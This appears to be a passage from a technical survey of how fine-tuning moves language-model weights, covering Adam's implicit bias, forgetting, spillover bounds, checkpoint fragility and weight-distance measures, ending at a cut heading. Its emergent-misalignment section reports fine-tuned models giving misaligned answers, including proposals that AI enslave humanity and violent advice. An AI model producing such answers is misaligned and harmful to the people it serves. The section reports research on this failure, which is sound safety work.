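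Larger batches reduce gradient noise and bring Adam closer to sign descent. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, compared optimizers on two image tasks and three language tasks, including fine-tuning a small pretrained model to answer questions. They raised the batch size in stages up to the whole dataset and tuned the learning rate each time. Sign descent did poorly with small batches, sometimes worse than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). On the full dataset, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, and beat Adam on some problems. The evidence is about training loss, though, and two optimizers can lower the loss equally fast while moving the weights to different places.

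### What Adam favors in the long run

Theorists have separately studied which solution Adam approaches if training never stops. They again consider a classifier that fits every label, so its weights grow without limit and only their direction affects its decisions. They describe that direction by its margin, the smallest score by which the classifier gets any training example right, relative to the size of the weights. Gradient descent tends toward a large margin when size is measured by the Euclidean norm.

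Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Flavors of Margin* for networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. Each method in a family that includes gradient descent and sign descent tends toward directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin in its own norm, which for sign descent is the maximum norm. Adam would have the same bias as sign descent if it behaved like sign descent indefinitely.

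Recent results differ on which margin Adam favors, largely because they rest on different assumptions. Earlier proofs that Adam favors the Euclidean margin kept ε in the formula. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients eventually become smaller than ε, and Adam turns into gradient descent. Proofs that set ε to zero, use the full dataset in every step, and shrink the learning rate show that Adam favors the maximum-norm margin instead.

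Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, showed that the second result depends on the batch size. They built datasets on which Adam with one example per step provably converges to the Euclidean solution, while full-batch Adam converges to the maximum-norm one. In these datasets, all the features of an example have the same absolute value. On ordinary random data, one-example Adam went to a third direction, which was closer to the Euclidean solution than the direction full-batch Adam found. Signum, a form of sign descent with momentum, kept its maximum-norm bias at every batch size if its momentum was high enough.

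*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) shows that the learning-rate schedule matters even for full-batch Adam. For a three-layer network, the maximum-norm result holds if the learning rate shrinks faster than t^(−2/3). For deep linear networks, the paper proves that if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than t^(−1/6) or stays constant, no fixed convex measure of size, including any squared norm, describes what Adam favors in every run. In that case, the relative sizes of √v̂ settle to values that depend on the whole history of training. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with fixed learning rates for each weight, and two runs on the same data can end in different directions because they started from different weights.

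Fine-tuning for a few epochs never gets near these limits, so the theorems don't determine where a short run ends. But they do show that a developer can't assume Adam's solution is the smallest in the maximum norm, or in any other fixed norm, just because its first steps look like sign descent.

### Penalties and weight decay

An explicit penalty partly restores the difference between strong and weak weights that a step limit loses under Adam. If the loss in the two-weight example includes a Euclidean penalty with α = 2, ten steps of sign descent still bring the strong weight to 0.5. The weak weight, which would also reach 0.5 without the penalty, instead alternates between 0 and 0.05, on either side of its penalized optimum of 0.048.

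However, Adam distorts the penalty during training. The penalty adds α(θ − θ₀) to each weight's gradient, and Adam divides the sum by √v̂. If two weights have the same displacement but typical gradient sizes of 1 and 0.01, the pull back toward θ₀ is 100 times weaker on the first, as long as the penalty's own contribution is small. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) identified this problem in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* for the ordinary penalty centered on zero, and the algebra is the same for one centered on θ₀. On a convex loss, the distortion matters only if training stops before convergence, because the penalized minimum doesn't depend on the optimizer.

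Their solution, AdamW, takes the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights separately. In the form common in software, the update is

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − η · λ · θ

where λ is now the decay strength and not a curvature. Every weight shrinks at the same relative rate. This lowered test error by about 15 percent relative to Adam with the ordinary penalty on image classification. It isn't a plain Euclidean penalty either. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that, if the rescaling were fixed, it would amount to a penalty that charges each weight in proportion to the typical size of its gradient.

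Like ordinary weight decay, AdamW's decay pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward θ₀, but it hardly moves them in a short run. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, 200 steps of decay shrink the weights by 0.02 percent. At AdamW's usual settings, therefore, only the number of steps and the learning rate meaningfully limit how far the weights move from their pretrained values.

Replacing θ with θ − θ₀ in the decay term would pull each weight toward its pretrained value. Under sign-like steps, a weight would then stop moving outward at a displacement of 1/λ, where the decay cancels the step. This limit again confines the weights to a box, now centered on θ₀. Keeping every weight within 0.001 of its pretrained value would require λ = 1,000, far above the usual settings.

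### Optimizer choice and forgetting

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that SGD preserved old abilities less well than Adam. If Euclidean closeness were what preserved those abilities, SGD should have done better, because stopping SGD early does resemble a Euclidean penalty. They pretrained small GPT-2 models with either AdamW or Muon, a newer optimizer that gives the update to each weight matrix roughly equal strength in all of the matrix's directions. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, instruction following and code with several optimizers, and measured forgetting as the loss on held-out pretraining text.

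Liu and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, saved models partway through each run, and compared optimizers at equal performance on the new task. Comparing one run of each optimizer would have been misleading, since a lower learning rate usually means both less learning and less forgetting. Models forgot least when fine-tuned with the optimizer used in pretraining, whether that was AdamW or Muon. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more for the same amount of learning. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics, AdamW also gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

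Liu and colleagues approximate forgetting in one layer as the average of ½‖ΔW·x‖², where ΔW is the change in the layer's weight matrix and x is the layer's input on pretraining text. An Adam-like update limits the largest entry of ΔW, so no output of the layer can change by more than that entry times the sum of the absolute values in x. This sum is relatively small when most of the inputs are near zero, and they measured sparser inputs in models pretrained with AdamW than with Muon. An update can therefore have a large Euclidean norm and still have little effect on pretraining text.

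The supporting theorem needs strong assumptions about how updates and activations align, and it covers a family of optimizers that does not include plain SGD. The experiments match runs by how much they learned but not by how far they moved from θ₀, so they do not show whether SGD forgot more because it moved farther or because it moved in worse directions.

Other evidence for a mismatch effect is more mixed. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also found worse results, and greater sensitivity to the strength of the updates, when the optimizer changed between pretraining and fine-tuning. Limiting the updates with LoRA let Muon match Adam. Liu and colleagues found that for every LoRA model, some full fine-tuning run with the original optimizer produced one that learned more and forgot less. The two results are compatible, since LoRA can narrow the gap between optimizers without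 being the best choice overall. *MuonAll* (2025) cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW in SFT of a publicly available model, but that work compared performance, not forgetting.

The largest study so far, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, November 2026), complicates the rule further. It reported nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 million to 600 million weights. On models pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with AdamW consistently beat fine-tuning with Muon. On models pretrained with Muon, neither optimizer was consistently better, so matching the optimizers consistently helped only with AdamW.

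Their main comparison was between models pretrained with Muon and models pretrained with AdamW. After little pretraining, the Muon models learned more and forgot less in fine-tuning. With enough pretraining data, the order reversed, even though the Muon models had the lower pretraining loss throughout. On one mathematics dataset, the reversal came at 320 tokens of pretraining text per weight for the 30-million-weight models and at 10 for the 600-million-weight models. Kosson and colleagues followed a common guideline and used about 20 tokens per weight.

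Li, Gai and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much disturbance a pretrained model's predictions can withstand. They measure this as the gap between the correct token's raw score and the average score of the other tokens, divided by the spread of those other scores. The larger this ratio, the more the scores can shift before a wrong token overtakes the correct one. The ratio was larger for models pretrained with Muon after little pretraining, but larger for those pretrained with AdamW after a lot. Their proof covers only a single training step in a simple linear memory, with gradient descent standing in for AdamW. If the explanation is right, the same change in a model's outputs can cause different amounts of forgetting depending on how the model was pretrained, and no measure of distance from θ₀ alone would capture the difference.

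## How a small change in weights produces a large change in behavior

The linear approximation that made fine-tuning look like regression also shows why a short displacement can have a large effect. If the model has a single output, J(x) is one row of derivatives, and the approximate change in output is

J(x)Δ = ‖J(x)‖ · ‖Δ‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the displacement and the row of derivatives. Parameter distance is only the middle factor. The first depends on the model and the input, and it can be large because it combines the derivatives for every weight. The cosine depends on direction. A random displacement in a model with 7 billion weights typically has a cosine of about 0.00001, so it does almost nothing for its length. Fine-tuning is far from random, because each gradient step is a combination of the derivative rows for the training examples.

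### One unit with 4,096 inputs

A unit in a layer with 4,096 inputs multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the results. In this example, each input is either 1 or −1, and the weights are random with a typical size of 0.02. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum has a typical size of 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28.

If every weight changes by 0.001, a twentieth of its typical size, the effect depends on how many of these changes have the same sign as the corresponding input.

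| Signs that match the input | Length of displacement | Shift in the unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.064 | 4.1 |
| 60 percent | 0.064 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.064 | about 0.06 |

When every weight change matches the sign of its input, the output moves by more than three times its usual spread, compared with a twentieth of that spread when the signs are random. The ratio between the two is 64, the square root of the number of inputs, so it is larger in wider layers.

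Training on one example produces the first row. The gradient for each weight is its input times a factor shared by the whole unit. Adam's early steps are nearly equal in size, so the weights in a unit either all move in the direction of their inputs' signs or all move in the opposite direction. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundred such steps change each weight by about 0.001. In a batch, the inputs differ between examples, so the weight changes only partly agree with any one example's inputs. The changes due to any pattern the examples share still accumulate from step to step.

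The rows can also represent one displacement applied to three inputs. If training has matched the weights to one input, the output for a second input that shares 60 percent of the first input's signs shifts by 0.82, or about two-thirds of the usual spread, even though the second input was never in the training data.

### From scores to sentences

Later layers can amplify or dampen such a shift before it reaches the raw token scores, called logits. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.9 and all other tokens have negligible probability. The leading tokens' probabilities are then 52.5 and 47.5 percent. If fine-tuning raises the second logit by 0.2, the two probabilities swap, and a model that always picks the most likely token now picks the other one. The KL divergence at that position is only 0.005. If the first logit had been 7.0, the same shift would not have changed the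 model's choice.

Each token a model chooses becomes part of the input for the next one. If one model starts its answer with "Yes" and the other with "No", the rest will differ even if both would continue any given text in the same way. Suppose two models pick the same next token 99 percent of the time when given the same text. The chance that they write the same 200-token answer is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a synonym or a comma, but a different first word may also lead one model to refuse a request and the other to comply.

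### Why an edit spreads to other inputs

The input that shared 60 percent of its signs illustrates a more general result. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, fitting a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs by a minimum amount. By contrast, Prashant and colleagues gave an upper bound on forgetting, which is compatible with no forgetting.

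In the theorem, gradient descent with squared loss fits a small set of examples with far fewer outputs than the model has weights. A separate off-target distribution can contain any inputs whose outputs the developer didn't mean to change, such as inputs from an old task or safety-relevant prompts. The spillover is half the average squared change in output on this distribution.

The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of weight displacements that are linear combinations of the Jacobian rows of the fine-tuning examples. If the Jacobian never changed, gradient descent could not leave this space. The tangent-space overlap, γ, is the smallest root-mean-square change in off-target outputs that a displacement of length 1 in this space can cause. If γ is above zero, moving the weights in any direction within this space also changes the off-target outputs.

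The lower bound is

spillover ≥ c · (γ · ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

Here r₀ is the list of gaps between the model's initial outputs and their targets, σ is the largest change in the fine-tuning outputs that a displacement of length 1 can cause at θ₀, and c is a universal constant.

The proof starts with a lower bound of ‖r₀‖/(2σ) on the displacement needed to close the gaps, where the 2 allows for some growth in the Jacobian along the way. Nearly all of this displacement lies in the tangent space, because the Jacobian rows hardly rotate while the weights stay close to θ₀. The part outside grows with the square of ‖r₀‖, so it is negligible for a small edit. By the definition of γ, the part inside changes the off-target outputs by at least γ times its length. The error from treating the model as linear is too small to cancel this change. The proof therefore depends on the weights staying close to θ₀, which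 is usually a reason to expect little damage.

The bound does not depend on parameter distance. If every derivative in the model were a hundred times larger, the fit would need a displacement a hundred times shorter, but the bound would be the same because γ and σ would grow by the same factor. In the 4,096-input unit, with one training example and off-target inputs that share 60 percent of its signs, γ is 12.8 and σ is 64. Their ratio is 0.2, so any edit to the example's output changes the other outputs by a fifth as much, whether training completes the edit or stops halfway.

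Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models, including linear regression and a single attention layer followed by a small network. They pretrained each model on two populations of inputs, A and B, changed the labels of a few examples from A, and fine-tuned on those examples for 50 Adam steps. Each population varied mainly along 6 of 80 dimensions, and the researchers controlled how many of the six the populations shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, increasing the number of shared dimensions from zero to six raised the average squared change on B from 0.0026 to 0.156 in the linear model and from 0.006 to 0.149 in the attention model. When all six are shared, the two populations are identical, so the change on B is ordinary generalization. The evidence for the theorem comes from the intermediate cases, where the change closely followed the measured overlap.

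They also added a Euclidean penalty toward the pretrained weights. The attention model's weights moved much less, but when the overlap was large, its outputs on B still changed a lot. In another test, they spread population B more widely, which put its inputs farther from the fine-tuning examples, and spillover increased. They count this as evidence against the idea that an edit mainly affects similar inputs. At least in the linear model, part of the increase occurs simply because the same change in weights has a bigger effect on the output when the input is larger.

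The theorem assumes squared loss rather than the log-probability loss used to train language models, and it requires a near-linear regime in which gradient descent fits the examples completely. Because γ is a minimum over all directions in the tangent space, adding examples cannot raise it. With thousands of examples it may be close to zero, making the bound uninformative even if most directions overlap heavily. Spillover also includes every change in output, harmful or beneficial. Awasthi and colleagues offer the result as a plausible explanation of safety failures after fine-tuning and acknowledge that confirming it will take more detailed experiments on real language models.

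### Why some checkpoints are more fragile

The Jacobian depends on the pretrained weights, so a displacement that is harmless to one model can damage another, even when both compute the same function. In the two-weight model, adding 0.1 to b raises the output by 10 percent at (1, 1) but doubles it at (10, 0.1).

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a similar approximation for the loss on pretraining text. Late in pretraining the gradient of this loss is close to zero, so the first-order term nearly vanishes. The increase in loss after fine-tuning is then roughly

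½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of the displacement. (The curvature λ in the earlier sections belonged to the new task's loss.) When κ is large, often described as high sharpness, a model can forget a lot over a short distance.

Longer pretraining tends to make models more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. More pretraining always gave a better model before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse on an instruction-following test than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining.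 They did not see it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may set in later for larger models or not at all.

Springer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of pretrained models to separate the fragility of the checkpoint from the effects of any particular dataset. The models had 15 million to 90 million weights and were pretrained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. After adding noise of a fixed size, they measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, on pretraining text. The same noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. With enough pretraining, this extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model. Larger noise made this happen sooner. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, although a fixed learning rate only roughly fixes how far the weights move.

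A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Noise in one layer reaches the output through the weights of the other, so each new feature gives noise another path to the output. If the layers have width d and the noise on each weight has standard deviation s, learning a feature of strength q removes q² of error but adds about 2ds²q of error from noise. With d = 100 and s = 0.05, learning any feature weaker than 0.5 increases the noisy network's total error. Similarly, noise barely affects the two-weight model at (0.01, 0.01), where it has learned almost nothing.

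The learning-rate schedule in pretraining also affects how much a small change in weights alters behavior. Gradient descent diverges in any direction where the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, so a high learning rate keeps training out of sharply curved regions. Most pretraining runs lower the rate toward the end, which raises this limit on curvature. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, added Gaussian noise to checkpoints of five language models and measured the KL divergence between the noisy and original versions. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that period and rose steeply once the rate started to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

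Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to this decay in the learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone, but they say their evidence is correlational. The small models of Springer and colleagues are a partial counterexample, because they all ended pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more fragile. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

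Watts and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing how they pretrained models of 20 million to 150 million weights. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods both reduced forgetting for the same loss on the new task, even when they made the base model slightly worse. For a 60-million-weight model, lowering the learning rate over the last 20 percent of training gave the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5 percent gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

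Watts and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer designed to find flat regions. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. After fine-tuning on code to the same loss on the new task, the 60-million-weight model's pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 when it was pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 when it was pretrained with AdamW. SAM models were also more robust to random noise of 0.9 to 2.5 percent of each layer's norm. The researchers found lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction in the SAM models, and they attribute the gain to this lower curvature rather than to shorter displacements.

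To test this at a larger scale, they used SAM to train OLMo-2-1B on another 50 billion tokens after its first 4 trillion. This reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22 percent on another and 35 percent on instruction following, but did not reduce it on a music dataset. They also rounded the weights to 4 bits, which shifts them in a way unrelated to any new task. SAM cut the resulting loss in benchmark performance by 40 percent. About four-fifths of the gap between the rounded models trained with and without SAM comes from one of the ten benchmarks, a test of grade-school mathematics.

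The curvature formula was only moderately accurate. It usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, especially at high fine-tuning learning rates. A developer also can't use it before fine-tuning, because κ depends on the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of a narrow dataset changing a model broadly is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security vulnerabilities. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers to philosophical questions proposed that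 AI should enslave humanity, and other answers contained harmful or violent advice.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. The educational version is the more informative control because its answers still contained vulnerabilities, so insecure code alone was not enough and the effect depended on the request it answered. The same answer has different derivatives in the Jacobian when it follows a different prompt, so training on it pushes the weights in a different direction.

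The effect is easy to produce but hard to characterize. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it and then tried to reverse it by training on well-behaved examples. A few examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length between the two datasets. When the lengths were equalized, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Claims about the permanence of the change therefore need controls for superficial features of the data such as response length.

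In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how the broad change develops during training. They used LoRA to fine-tune several models, mostly with 32 billion weights, on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment on unrelated questions increased steadily as the training loss fell. To see whether a different training path would lead to a less misaligned model, they then trained on the financial data with various learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None of these runs produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at the same or lower training loss. If this holds generally, stopping earlier reduces misalignment mainly by leaving the narrow task less well learned.

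Fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment even without overtly harmful data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activations on the training prompts and on unrelated prompts in directions that overlapped moderately to strongly. The shifts were more alike for unrelated prompts whose activations had resembled those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. This roughly fits the spillover theorem, but the evidence is correlational, and similar activations don't guarantee similar Jacobians. The damage also varied by question, with harmlessness scores from 73 to 99.

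A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice without changing its other behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that the general solution is much easier to reach than this narrow one, according to measures of efficiency and stability. A small example shows how this difference could arise and what it would mean for limits on parameter distance.

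Suppose one weight affects advice on every subject and another affects only financial advice. The model's tendency to give risky financial advice has a derivative of 1 with respect to the general weight and 0.5 with respect to the financial weight. Training has to raise this tendency by 1.

| Solution | Change in (general, financial) weight | Length | Change on financial prompts | Change on other prompts |
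|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.89 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gradient descent, stopped halfway | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Sign descent | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.94 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Narrow solution | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent mainly changes the general weight because its derivative is larger. Stopping training halfway or adding a Euclidean penalty shortens the displacement without changing its direction, so the change on other prompts is always 80 percent of the change on financial ones. The narrow solution is more than twice as far from the starting weights as the broad one, so a developer who capped parameter distance at 1 would allow the broad solution and rule out the narrow one. For training to favor the narrow solution, the developer would have to include other prompts in the loss, for example by penalizing changes in the model's outputs on them.

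## Weight-space measures and what they miss

In the financial-advice example, the narrow solution is farther from the pretrained weights than the broad one by the Euclidean norm (2 versus 0.89). Counting changed weights reverses the order, because the narrow solution changes one weight and the broad one changes two. No measure of the weights alone accounts for how strongly the outputs respond to changes in them.

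### What each measure computes

All the usual measures start from the displacement Δ. Some treat it as one long list of numbers, while others keep each layer's changes in a matrix, where each row holds the changes to the weights entering one unit.

| Measure | What it computes | What affects it most | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm (Frobenius norm, for a matrix) | Square root of the sum of squared changes | Large individual changes | One pass over the weights |
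| Relative Euclidean norm | Euclidean norm of Δ divided by that of the pretrained weights | The same, plus the size of the original weights | One pass |
| L1 norm | Sum of absolute changes | Many small changes | One pass |
| Maximum norm | Largest absolute change | One weight | One pass |
| Number of changed weights | How many weights differ | Numerical precision | One pass |
| Maximum absolute row sum (MARS) | Largest sum of absolute changes in any row | Changes concentrated on one unit | One pass |
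| Spectral norm | Largest change in a layer's output for an input of length 1 | Changes that reinforce one another | Repeated matrix multiplications |
| Rank | Number of independent directions in the change | Tiny changes in new directions | A full matrix decomposition |

Suppose fine-tuning moves each of 7 billion weights by 0.002, the most that 200 full-sized Adam steps allow at a learning rate of 0.00001. The change has a maximum norm of 0.002, a Euclidean norm of 167 and an L1 norm of 14 million. Moving a single weight by 167 would give the same Euclidean norm, but the maximum norm would be about 84,000 times larger and the L1 norm smaller by the same factor.

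The relative norm compares the displacement of 167 with the norm of the original weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports a mean absolute weight of 0.0124 for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Seven billion weights with that mean absolute value have a Euclidean norm of at least 1,040, so the displacement is at most 16 percent of the norm. A single ratio for the whole model can hide a large relative change in a small layer, which is a reason to compute the ratio layer by layer.

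The matrix measures also depend on where the changes are. Here are three ways to place changes of 0.03 and 0.04 in a layer with two inputs and two outputs.

| Rows of the displacement | Euclidean | L1 | Maximum | Changed weights | Spectral | MARS | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.04) and (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1 |
| (0.03, 0) and (0.04, 0) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 |
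| (0.03, 0) and (0, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 |

The first four measures are the same for all of these matrices. In the first matrix, both changes affect the same output, so inputs of 1 and 1 shift that output by 0.07. That shift is the matrix's MARS norm, the largest shift in any one output when no input exceeds 1 in absolute value. The spectral norm instead limits the length of the input vector to 1. The largest shift is then 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.05, from the input (0.6, 0.8). In the third matrix, the two changes act on separate inputs and outputs, and no input of length 1 shifts the output by more than 0.04.

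Rank is the most sensitive of these measures to tiny changes. Replacing the last zero in the first matrix with 0.000001 raises the rank from 1 to 2 but barely changes the norms. Researchers therefore often use an "effective rank", which discounts very weak directions.

These measures require very different amounts of computation. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 17 million entries, which a computer can subtract and sum almost instantly. Estimating the spectral norm takes tens of multiplications by that matrix. A full decomposition takes on the order of 4,096³ operations, about 4,000 times as many as a single pass over the entries.

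### Why a large distance can mean little

Reordering a network's hidden units, like rescaling them, can make these norms large without changing the outputs. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so exchanging two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and another has −1 and 5. Exchanging them gives a displacement of length √26, or about 5.1, while the original weights have length 6.2. If a wide layer has random weights with mean zero, shuffling all its units moves the weights by about 1.41 times their norm, a relative change of 141 percent.

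Attention weights can also be changed without changing the model's function. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to rotate the "value" matrix, which extracts information from each token, and undo the rotation in the "output" matrix that follows. Before training a 4-billion-weight model with RL, the researchers applied such rotations to two of its layers. In one of them, they also reordered the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). In those two layers, the positions of the weights changed by RL overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, although both runs started from the same function. The overlap stayed high in the untouched layers. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the pretrained weights steer the updates. Part of the drop may come from reordering the heads, which moves the same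 update to different positions.

Small fine-tuning steps are unlikely to swap two units, so permutations matter mostly when comparing models trained separately. Drift along rescaling directions is more plausible, at least under Adam. In the two-weight model y = a·b·x, the weights (2, 0.5) give the same function as (1, 1). To raise the output from (2, 0.5), gradient descent moves along (0.5, 2), which is perpendicular to (2, −0.5), the direction in which the output stays constant. Sign descent, which Adam resembles, moves along (1, 1), and about a quarter of that step's squared length lies in the constant-output direction. Adam can therefore add distance that has no effect on behavior.

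Other directions have little effect without being exact symmetries. A language model has a row of input weights for each token in its vocabulary. If fine-tuning changes the row for a rare token, the outputs stay the same on every text that lacks the token (provided the model doesn't reuse the row to score outputs). A result from Zhu and colleagues indicates how far the weights can move in such directions. If a small update changes the output probabilities by a KL divergence of at most K, its Euclidean length is at most about

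√(2K/μ)

where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the output probabilities in any direction the update uses. With K = 0.01, the limit is 0.14 if μ is 1 and 14 if μ is 0.0001. Weighting each direction by its sensitivity gives the Fisher-weighted distance, which approximates KL divergence for small displacements.

### MARS distance and the projection method

Early methods for keeping fine-tuned weights near θ₀ used the Euclidean norm, mostly by default. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) objected in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* that nobody had justified this choice, and compared the Euclidean norm with the maximum absolute row sum (MARS) norm on image classifiers.

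Gouk and colleagues' theoretical case for MARS concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. The filter can be written out as one large matrix in which it appears once per position. With 3,136 positions (a 56-by-56 grid), the Euclidean norm of that matrix is 56 times the filter's own, but its largest row sum is no larger than the filter's. A bound based on MARS therefore doesn't grow with image resolution. They proved both Euclidean and MARS bounds on the gap between training and test performance, and both shrink as the permitted distance from θ₀ shrinks. The bounds also double with each layer, so for a hundred-layer network they are far too loose to predict error rates. They give a reason to try MARS, but the experiments have to show whether it works.

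Gouk and colleagues also questioned the distance penalty. For a linear model with a convex loss, each penalty strength corresponds to a radius around θ₀, so penalizing distance is equivalent to capping it. This equivalence assumes that training reaches a point where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero. Developers usually stop training when accuracy levels off. In Gouk and colleagues' runs with a MARS penalty, the gradient at that point was about as large as at the start, so the penalty strength didn't determine which region training had searched.

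Even at convergence, the radius depends on the task. With curvature 10 and α = 2, the penalized solution lies 83 percent of the way to the new task's optimum. Under the same penalty, the weights therefore move 0.83 if that optimum is at distance 1 and 8.3 if it is at distance 10.

The projection method sets the radius directly. After each optimizer step, it subtracts the pretrained weights from the current ones in each layer and measures the size of the difference. If the size exceeds a chosen limit γ, the method shrinks the difference until its size equals γ. For the Euclidean norm, it scales the whole matrix by one factor. For MARS, it scales only the rows that exceed the limit, each by its own factor. With γ = 0.035, the Euclidean version multiplies every entry of the three matrices above by 0.7. The MARS version halves the row (0.03, 0.04), but in the third matrix it leaves 0.03 unchanged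 and reduces 0.04 to 0.035.

The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, on seven datasets with five random seeds each. The table gives test accuracy in percent for three of the datasets and the mean over all seven.

| Method | Aircraft | Pets | Caltech | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distance limit | 51.8 | 84.2 | 75.3 | 71.4 |
| Euclidean penalty | 60.2 | 86.2 | 79.9 | 77.1 |
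| MARS penalty | 58.5 | 84.2 | 79.2 | 73.7 |
| Euclidean projection | 69.6 | 90.5 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| MARS projection | 72.0 | 89.2 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

Switching from a penalty to a projection helped more than switching norms. The MARS norm beat the Euclidean norm on five of the seven datasets under projection, but did worse on average under a penalty. On Caltech, a set of everyday object categories, the Euclidean penalty gave the best result. The experiments measured accuracy on the new task, not forgetting, so they support a distance cap only as a defense against overfitting. They also covered only image classifiers, and the theoretical argument relies on image resolution, which language models don't have.

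### How many weights change

Counting changed weights looks simple, but it has caused confusion. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights had not changed. After SFT, only 6 to 15 percent were unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread fairly evenly over the layers. In the four models tested, the average rank of the updates was over 99 percent of the maximum, so RL's changes were small by count but close to the largest possible by rank.

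Training only the changed weights was also enough to reproduce the results. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two runs with the remaining weights frozen. The new models did as well as the originals or better on every test, and more than 90 percent of their weights matched to within 0.00001. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates might explain why RL preserves old abilities better than SFT, although Shenfeld and colleagues later found that sparsity did not consistently track forgetting.

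Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. RL trains on answers the model already tends to give, which should require little change. They found that SFT on the model's own correct answers left about 91 percent of weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 percent unchanged. These runs used different base models and training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the data. The penalty on KL divergence that many RL methods include explains almost none of the sparsity, since 69.8 percent of weights were unchanged with it and 68.8 percent without it.

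### Rounding in bfloat16

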